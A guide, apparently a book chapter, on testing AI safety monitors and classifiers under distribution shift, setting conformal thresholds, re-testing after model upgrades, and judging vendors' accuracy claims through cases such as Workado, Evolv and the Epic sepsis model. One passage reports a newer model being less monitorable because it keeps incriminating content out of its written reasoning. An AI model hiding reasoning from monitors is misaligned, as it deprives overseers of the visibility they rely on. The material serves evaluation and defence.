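Leong measured how quickly a KS test reacts to five kinds of shift, using four safety classifiers. Two were small fine-tuned models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two were larger guards, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. In each of 800 runs, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts, then 300 from a shifted source, such as reworded harmful requests or Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.

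The alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the change when the test used the last 100 scores, and 45.6 prompts after it when the test used the last 200. The delay varied with both the classifier and the shift. Reworded prompts took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the two small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the guards. Llama Guard was slowest on Singlish, at 94 prompts. An operator should measure the delay for its own monitor.

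These figures are for an easy case, because every prompt after the change came from the new source and most of those prompts were harmful. Live traffic usually changes gradually and only in part. The experiment also does not show how far the classifiers' accuracy fell, as Leong acknowledges.

False alarms were the main weakness. All 800 runs eventually raised an alarm, but Leong counted only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, either the alarm came before the change or a matching stream with no change also raised one. Depending on the classifier, between 2.0% and 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams raised an alarm. A service with 10 million conversations a day would process 20,000 streams of that size, so even a 2% rate would give staff 400 false alarms about shift every day. A busy service should test larger samples less often, and set the alarm level for the whole period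 the test will run.

Ordinary variety in safe traffic caused more false alarms. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included code, creative writing and longer conversations, DeBERTa's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalculating the alarm level on a representative sample of the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%. CUSUM's false alarm rate reached 100% in one run of the experiment and 6.6% in another, and Leong did not resolve the contradiction. The silent run can supply the representative sample that either method needs.

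### Conformal thresholds

The monitor's own threshold also depends on a sample of past traffic. Conformal prediction is a way to set it with a guarantee on the false positive rate. The operator collects n scores from safe conversations that the monitor was not trained on, sorts them from smallest to largest and uses as the threshold the score in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where α is the target false positive rate and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 999 scores and a 1% target, k is 0.99 × 1,000, so the threshold is the 990th smallest score. The monitor flags anything higher.

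This works because, if nothing has changed, the score of one new safe conversation is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions when ranked with the 999. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower that probability.

The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores. It does not cover recall, so even a monitor that produced random numbers would meet it. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration samples. For a single sample of 999 scores, the true false positive rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

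The guarantee assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this assumption. It may fail if a few customers dominate the sample, and it will fail if the traffic has changed since the sample was collected. If new kinds of safe conversation score higher than the old ones, the false positive rate will exceed the target, as it did with the harmless Swahili conversations.

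Even without shift, the guarantee applies only to safe traffic as a whole. An operator that wants the same guarantee for each group of users needs a separate calibration sample and threshold for each group.

### Recalibrating after a shift

One proposed repair is to reuse the old labelled cases but give more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. As in importance sampling, each case's weight is how common such cases are in new traffic divided by how common they are in old traffic. A classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones can estimate this ratio. Weighting can restore the guarantee if the estimates are accurate and the right label for any given input has not changed.

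Leong tried this weighting with a conformal method that gives each prompt a set of possible labels ("safe", "unsafe", both or neither) and aims to include the right one 90% of the time. On reworded harmful prompts, Llama Guard's sets included the right label 17.5% of the time, down from 89% before the shift. Weighting raised this by 1.5 percentage points. The classifier had separated old from new prompts perfectly, so it gave every old case a ratio close to zero. The software then raised all these ratios to its minimum of 0.1, which left the old cases equally weighted, as they would be without weighting. This happened with three of the four classifiers, and the software gave no warning.

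Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions before training the classifier prevented the collapse. On a set of public jailbreaks, the share of prompts whose set included the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights collapsed again for both models.

This is only weak evidence that the repair works. The calibration cases were all safe and the later ones all unsafe, so the mix of labels had changed along with the inputs. Leong also did not measure how often the sets contained both labels, and a method that always returned "safe or unsafe" would include the right label every time but be useless. If unsafe conversations are rare, an operator can more easily restore the false positive rate by taking a fresh random sample of live traffic, treating it as safe and recalculating the threshold. The operator still has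 to measure recall on labelled unsafe cases.

### Upgrades and other reasons to test again

Upgrading the watched model is also a shift, even if users send exactly the same messages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it can better control its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

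This makes the number of flags hard to interpret after an upgrade. On more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and its other evaluations support that conclusion. But the number of flags would also halve if behaviour stayed the same and the monitor's recall fell by half. To distinguish between the two explanations, a tester needs cases of misbehaviour that were identified without the monitor.

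The most efficient way to check recall after an upgrade is to run the same unsafe prompts through both versions. Suppose the monitor caught 285 of 300 cases with the old model and catches 274 with the new one, missing 14 that it used to catch and catching 3 that it used to miss. If the upgrade had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Comparing the two recall figures alone could miss the change, because their 95% intervals overlap. If the monitor reads replies, someone must check before this comparison that the new model's replies are still unsafe.

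Other changes call for new tests as well.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer upgrades, fine-tunes or compresses the watched model | Recall on the same prompts, a silent run and the threshold; refit a probe if recall has fallen |
| Someone changes the monitor's model, instructions or token cap | All six release steps, including failure to answer on unsafe cases |
| The operator changes its policy | Labels first, then recall and false positives |
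| The service adds a language, tool or type of customer | Tests on that slice, and its false positive rate |
| A shift alarm goes off | Labels for a sample of the new inputs, then the threshold |
| A user or reviewer finds harm that the monitor missed | Recall on new cases of that kind, and a search of past logs |
| The end date in the claim arrives | All six release steps |

Some of these changes are outside the operator's control. The provider of a rented language model may update it, which changes any monitor built on it. Breck and colleagues advise teams to subscribe to announcements about every system they depend on, and to make sure the people who run those systems know who uses them.

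They also suggest that the operator choose the end date by running monitors of different ages on the same recent labelled cases and plotting performance against age. If a three-month-old version performs as well as the current one but a six-month-old version misses twice as many attacks, the operator should schedule the next full test for between three and six months after release.

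## Judging whether a published claim goes beyond its evidence

Most people who choose a monitor can't run tests like these, so they must decide how much of a product page or blog post to believe. They can start by comparing the wording of the claim with the kind of evidence behind it.

| Wording | What someone must show | Who can show it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Detected 95% on this dataset" | Recall and false positive rate at one threshold, with the dataset's name, version and size | The developer | A rerun on the same data with a clearly different result |
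| "Generalises to held-out sources" | Both rates for each source, none of which influenced the training, design or threshold | The developer, or an outsider with new data | A source of the stated kind on which either rate misses its limit |
| "Works on this live traffic" | Flags, delays and failures in a silent run, and recall on unsafe cases that resemble the traffic | The operator, or a vendor with access to the operator's traffic | Live results outside the limits |
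| "Covers all attacks" | A reason why no unsafe input can get through, such as software that accepts only listed commands | Whoever enforces the restriction | A single miss |

Each wording needs its own evidence, because a good result for one is only weak evidence for the next. A claim that fills in every blank in the template given earlier will usually match one of the first three wordings.

### Signs of overclaiming

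None of the following proves that a claim is false, but each suggests a question for the vendor.

- The vendor gives an AUROC without a threshold. What is the recall at a false positive rate that an operator could accept?
- The vendor gives a single blended score, such as accuracy or an average F1. How many hits, misses and false alarms were there in each category?
- There is no false positive rate on ordinary traffic. Would a monitor that flagged everything have done just as well?
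- The test cases come from the same sources as the training data. What happens on a source that the developer left out?
- Nobody outside the company knows what the test set contains. How large is it, where did the cases come from, and what share are unsafe?
- Someone with a stake in the result paid for the test. Who chose the data and settings, and who could change the report before publication?
- The monitor beats only weak rivals. How does a plain classifier do when trained on the same data?

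### Workado's 98% accuracy

Between November 2022 and June 2024, a company now called Workado advertised a detector for AI-written text. It claimed 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude, Bard and others, and said the training data included blog posts and Wikipedia. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against the company. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built, trained or tested the model behind the product. It had used a free model that students in Norway made for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

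The students published results for their detectors on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The model scored 98.2% on research abstracts, close to the advertised figure. They had also tested it on other kinds of writing that were much more like what Workado's customers submitted. On that writing, its best accuracy was 74.5%, and it detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts, according to the complaint.

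The students claimed a result on a named dataset, which is the first kind of claim in the table. Workado turned it into a claim about marketing copy and about AI models that the students had not used for training. The better evidence was already public, so anyone who looked up the model could have found the problem without running a test.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has tested them. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, the company may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and keep records of its tests. The required records make a useful list of what to ask any vendor for:

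- the sources of the test data and the share of cases in each class;
- how the processing of the test data differed from that of the training data;
- the steps taken to avoid overlap between the two;
- the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use;
- the statistical analysis, including tables of right and wrong verdicts for each class;
- any evidence that contradicts the claim, including customers' complaints.

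The order doesn't require outside testing. Two advocacy groups asked for it, and the FTC replied that the duty to hold sufficient evidence already addressed the problem. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) also described a duty to post a statement of the evidence online within a day of making a claim, but the final order doesn't include it. The FTC can inspect Workado's records, but customers have to ask for them.

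### AI-text detectors on unfamiliar writing

The students had fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of the same type under several kinds of shift. The table shows results for a detector they trained on MAGE, a collection with ten kinds of writing and text from 27 AI models. For the second and third rows, they trained on nine kinds of writing and tested on the tenth.

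| Test data | AUROC | Recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE, familiar kinds of writing | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| MAGE, unfamiliar kind (average of ten) | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| MAGE, hardest unfamiliar kind | 0.825 | 27.4% |
| FAID, a collection of academic writing | 0.718 | 3.8% |
| HC3, a collection of ChatGPT and human answers | 0.988 | 89.6% |

When the kind of writing was new, average AUROC fell by about 5 points, but recall fell by 21 points. Another detector, trained on different data, had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but caught only 4.2% of the AI-written text there. If a vendor published only the AUROC, the figure would be accurate, but readers would not learn that the detector is almost useless at the false positive rate used to measure recall.

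Even these recall figures are optimistic, because they are calculated with the threshold adjusted to keep false alarms at 1% on the new data, which an operator without labels can't do. The detectors rated 60.4% of 5,000 human-written texts of unfamiliar kinds as machine-written with at least 95% confidence.

Workado's detector seems to have failed in the opposite direction. If its two published figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, it correctly labelled about 96% of the human texts but missed nearly half of the AI ones. Shen and colleagues' work therefore explains why 98% on abstracts was no guide to performance on marketing copy, but nobody could have predicted from it which kind of error would increase, because a change of source can push scores up or down.

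The HC3 result shows that a detector can transfer well, but an operator has to test whether a particular detector does. Training on several collections narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it. Adapting the detector with ten labelled texts of each class from the new kind of writing, then combining the adapted detector with the original, raised average recall from 58.8% to 69.0%.

Shen and colleagues also found that plain RoBERTa detectors matched or beat most of the specialised detectors that researchers had published alongside new benchmarks. Those researchers had often compared their detectors with a 2019 classifier without retraining it. One specialised detector caught 63.5% of peer reviews written by GPT-4o at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while plain RoBERTa caught all of them. A claim to outperform existing tools may therefore reflect better training data rather than a better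 design.

### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners for the entrances of schools, hospitals and stadiums. In November 2024 the FTC alleged that the company falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. At the time, more than 800 US schools had the scanners.

"All weapons" is a universal claim, so a single missed weapon refutes it. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was later used to stab a student. After school officials raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate staff have to search many of the people coming in, which removes much of the advantage over a metal detector. The scanner might have roughly met each half of the advertisement at some setting, but it couldn't meet both at the same setting.

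The allegations about testing are just as relevant to AI monitors. Evolv promoted a report by a sports security centre as the work of a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the complaint as alleging that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at its conferences. Readers of the published report could not have known about this involvement.

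Evolv also settled without admitting the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires Evolv to have reliable evidence before making any of ten kinds of claim. These include claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs and the results of any test. The order also gave some schools that signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 the right to cancel. It excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, presumably because they had already seen the scanner work in their own building.

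Results from other sites are mixed. According to the digital rights group EFF, a trial in the New York subway produced 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans and found 12 knives and no guns. The false positive rate was about 4%, far below 50%, but if all 12 knives came from alarms, only about one alarm in eleven was correct. NBC Chicago reported that scanners in one Illinois school district found five knives and repeatedly flagged laptops. Recall can't be calculated in either case because nobody knows how many weapons got through.

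### The Epic Sepsis Model

In a precedent from medicine, outsiders measured both kinds of error. Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 33% of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

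Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model for their hospital, as customers should before using it. Tuning the threshold could not have raised the AUROC, though refitting the model on local records might have. The study also covers only one hospital system, so it doesn't show how well the model performs elsewhere. But it is enough to refute any claim that the model would perform as advertised at every hospital that switched it on.

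The study also measured what the model added to ordinary care. Only 183 of the sepsis cases (7%) were both flagged by the model and not promptly treated with antibiotics. An operator can measure what a safety monitor adds by counting the unsafe conversations that it catches and the existing safeguards miss.

### Safetywashing

A published score can be correct and still not measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term to mean presenting a gain in general ability as progress in safety. They gave each of dozens of language models a single capability score, based on its results on ordinary tests of skills such as general knowledge and mathematics. The score was the first principal component of those results, which is the weighted sum that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated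 with capability across the models.

Scores on some safety benchmarks closely followed models' general capability. This was true of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, so a developer who reports a better TruthfulQA score may have only trained a more capable model. On other benchmarks, including a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models tended to do worse.

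The benefit can still be real when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more useful to the person asking, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation also depends on which models the researchers include, and it can change as developers adopt new training methods. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have a low correlation.

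*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) later examined more broadly whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. It reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found frequent problems with how researchers define and measure abstract qualities such as safety. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical tests to compare models.

If a vendor's new guard catches more harm than the old one but also runs on a larger base model, the larger model may explain the improvement. A tester can check this by giving that base model a plain prompt for the same task and comparing its results with the guard's. Only the guard's margin over the prompted model is evidence for the vendor's method. A customer who just wants fewer misses may not care what caused the improvement, but should know that a competitor could get the same gain by changing models.

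### Comparisons by interested parties

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on three datasets. The firm, which benchmarks AI models, produced the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, and four of the guard models are NVIDIA's. It discloses the partnership and states that it carried out the analysis independently. A sponsor's involvement is a reason to examine the choices behind a test. Readers can examine many of them here, since the datasets are public and the firm publishes its prompts and reports recall and the share of safe content allowed as well as the main score.

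The main score is the unweighted mean of F1 over the three datasets, even though F1 changes with the share of unsafe cases. A guard that catches 80% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would have an F1 of 0.86 on XSTest, where 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 0.65 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are unsafe, and about 0.0003 on a service where 1 conversation in 100,000 is unsafe.

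Other choices could favour particular guards:

- All three datasets have been public since 2023 or 2024, so developers may have trained on them.
- The Allen Institute for AI made both the WildGuard model and one of the datasets used to test it.
- NVIDIA's guards ran with their maker's own instructions, while several rivals ran with a safety policy that Artificial Analysis wrote. Those rivals are designed to take a policy, but another policy might have suited them better.
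- The test covered single prompts only, not replies, longer conversations or agents.

ToxicChat contains real users' prompts, about 4,700 of them harmless. Even if a guard raised no false alarms on those, the result would support only the claim that its false positive rate is below about 0.06%, which still allows up to about 6,000 false alarms a day on the service with 10 million conversations. The comparison is useful for making a shortlist, and Artificial Analysis itself describes it as less than a full benchmark launch.

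The French AI developer Mistral released a guard called Shieldstral without publishing results on major biosecurity tasks. LatchBio objects to this omission in *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. LatchBio makes software for biologists, so it has an interest in guards that don't block their work, and it ran the test on its own benchmark. Mistral had an interest in launching without unfavourable results. A buyer should treat any harm without a published result as untested, although leaving out a result is not a false claim.

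LatchBio gave six guards 33 disguised dangerous tasks and 40 legitimate research tasks. Llama Guard 4 did best, catching 76% of the dangerous tasks, but it also flagged 55% of the legitimate ones. It applied its indiscriminate weapons category 34 times to legitimate tasks and three times to dangerous ones. It labelled most of the dangerous tasks it caught as code interpreter abuse, so it may have been reacting to the scripts and data files in the requests rather than the danger, a possibility that recall alone would not have revealed.

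A third interested party is Mindgard, which sells security testing. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* warns that vendors who claim 95% to 98% accuracy often test on obvious attacks, and that inexperienced buyers then ask the same vendors how to run a trial. Its advice to have independent attackers test the buyer's own system is sound. But Mindgard reports that, in its work for customers, it has yet to see a guard that nobody could bypass. It gives no number of guards, attempts or successes, so readers can't check this claim any better than the ones it criticises. The finding is also unsurprising, since one successful attempt counts as a bypass.

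### When the criticism goes too far

Critics can overclaim as well. When the FTC announced its case against Workado, it said the product "did no better than a coin toss" and was 53% accurate on general-purpose content. In the complaint, 53.2% is the recall, and the best accuracy is 74.5%. A coin toss would flag half of the AI texts and half of the human texts, whereas Workado's detector probably flagged only about 4% of the human texts. The correct figures still show that the advertised 98.3% was badly wrong.

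LatchBio's evidence also doesn't fully support its title. LatchBio tested only classifiers that read a user's input, on 73 tasks, and accepts that developers have other safeguards. Only 33 of the tasks were dangerous, so the exact 95% interval for Llama Guard 4's recall is wide, at about 58% to 89%. LatchBio concludes from Shieldstral's AUROC of 0.41 that its ranking is backwards, but a standard approximation gives an interval of roughly 0.28 to 0.54, so the ranking may be no better than chance. That would still be reason enough not to rely on Shieldstral for such tasks. LatchBio also compares the guards' overall scores with a coin flip, but a rule that passed every task would have got 40 of the 73 right, and Llama Guard 4 got about 43. Like Young's test on 145 new prompts, LatchBio's can reveal a serious problem but is too small to measure it precisely.

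Vendors can have good reasons for keeping a test set secret. Once the cases are public, developers can train on them and attackers can study which ones get through. A public collection of disguised pathogen genomes would also be dangerous in itself. But a vendor can still publish the number of cases, their sources and dates, and the rules for labelling them. It can also let an outsider run the test, or publish a digital fingerprint of the file beforehand to prove that nobody changed it later. If the vendor does none of this, readers have to take its results on trust.

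A partly effective monitor may also be worth having. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* quotes the computer scientist Rachel Greenstadt, who says that Evolv's gains are real but that a big gap remains between promise and reality. KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools* reports that a Utah school district called its scanners an "effective deterrent" and pointed to a fall in the number of weapons brought in, though other changes at the schools might also explain the fall. The district pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and another $250,000 a year for staff to run the scanners. A school deciding whether that is worthwhile should compare the scanners with its alternatives, such as metal detectors or no screening, rather than with a perfect scanner.

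### Grading three product statements

The three statements below are invented.

*"Our guard caught 1,152 of 1,200 jailbreaks in version 2 of a public dataset, at a threshold that flagged 40 of 5,000 customer-service chats. We trained it on version 1."*

This statement is acceptable as a claim about one dataset and doesn't need rewording. It gives both error rates at the same threshold, includes the counts needed to calculate confidence intervals, and discloses the link to the training data. Because of that link, the result is not evidence of generalisation. A buyer should ask how many version 2 prompts are copies or rewordings of version 1 prompts, and whether the customer-service chats resemble the buyer's own traffic.

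*"Our probe generalises to unseen attacks, with an average AUROC of 0.97 on four datasets that we left out of training."*

The claim is partly supported. Holding out whole datasets is the right kind of test, but the probe could fail on one of them without the average showing it, and without a threshold nobody can tell how many attacks it would catch. "Unseen attacks" is also too broad. Even if the probe had met a stated recall on all four datasets, and they were a random sample of attack sources, the zero-error formula would only support a claim that it succeeds on at least about 47% of sources. A better version would be: "On four held-out datasets, recall ranged from 61% to 94% at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chats."

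*"Production-ready protection against every AI threat, independently verified at 99.2% accuracy."*

Suppose a vendor advertises a "production-ready" monitor that detects "every AI threat" with 99.2% accuracy, "independently verified". No test could support "every AI threat". If one input in 100,000 is a threat, a monitor that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate, which is more than the vendor claims. A buyer can't assess "independently verified" until the vendor names the tester and explains who paid, who chose the cases and who could edit the report. To support "production-ready", the vendor needs results from live traffic, and ideally a safety case that ties them to the limits the operator has set. If it has such results, it could write: "In a 30-day silent run on one bank's support chats, the monitor flagged 0.04% of conversations. It caught 270 of 300 test attacks that an outside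 firm wrote and sent through the same service."
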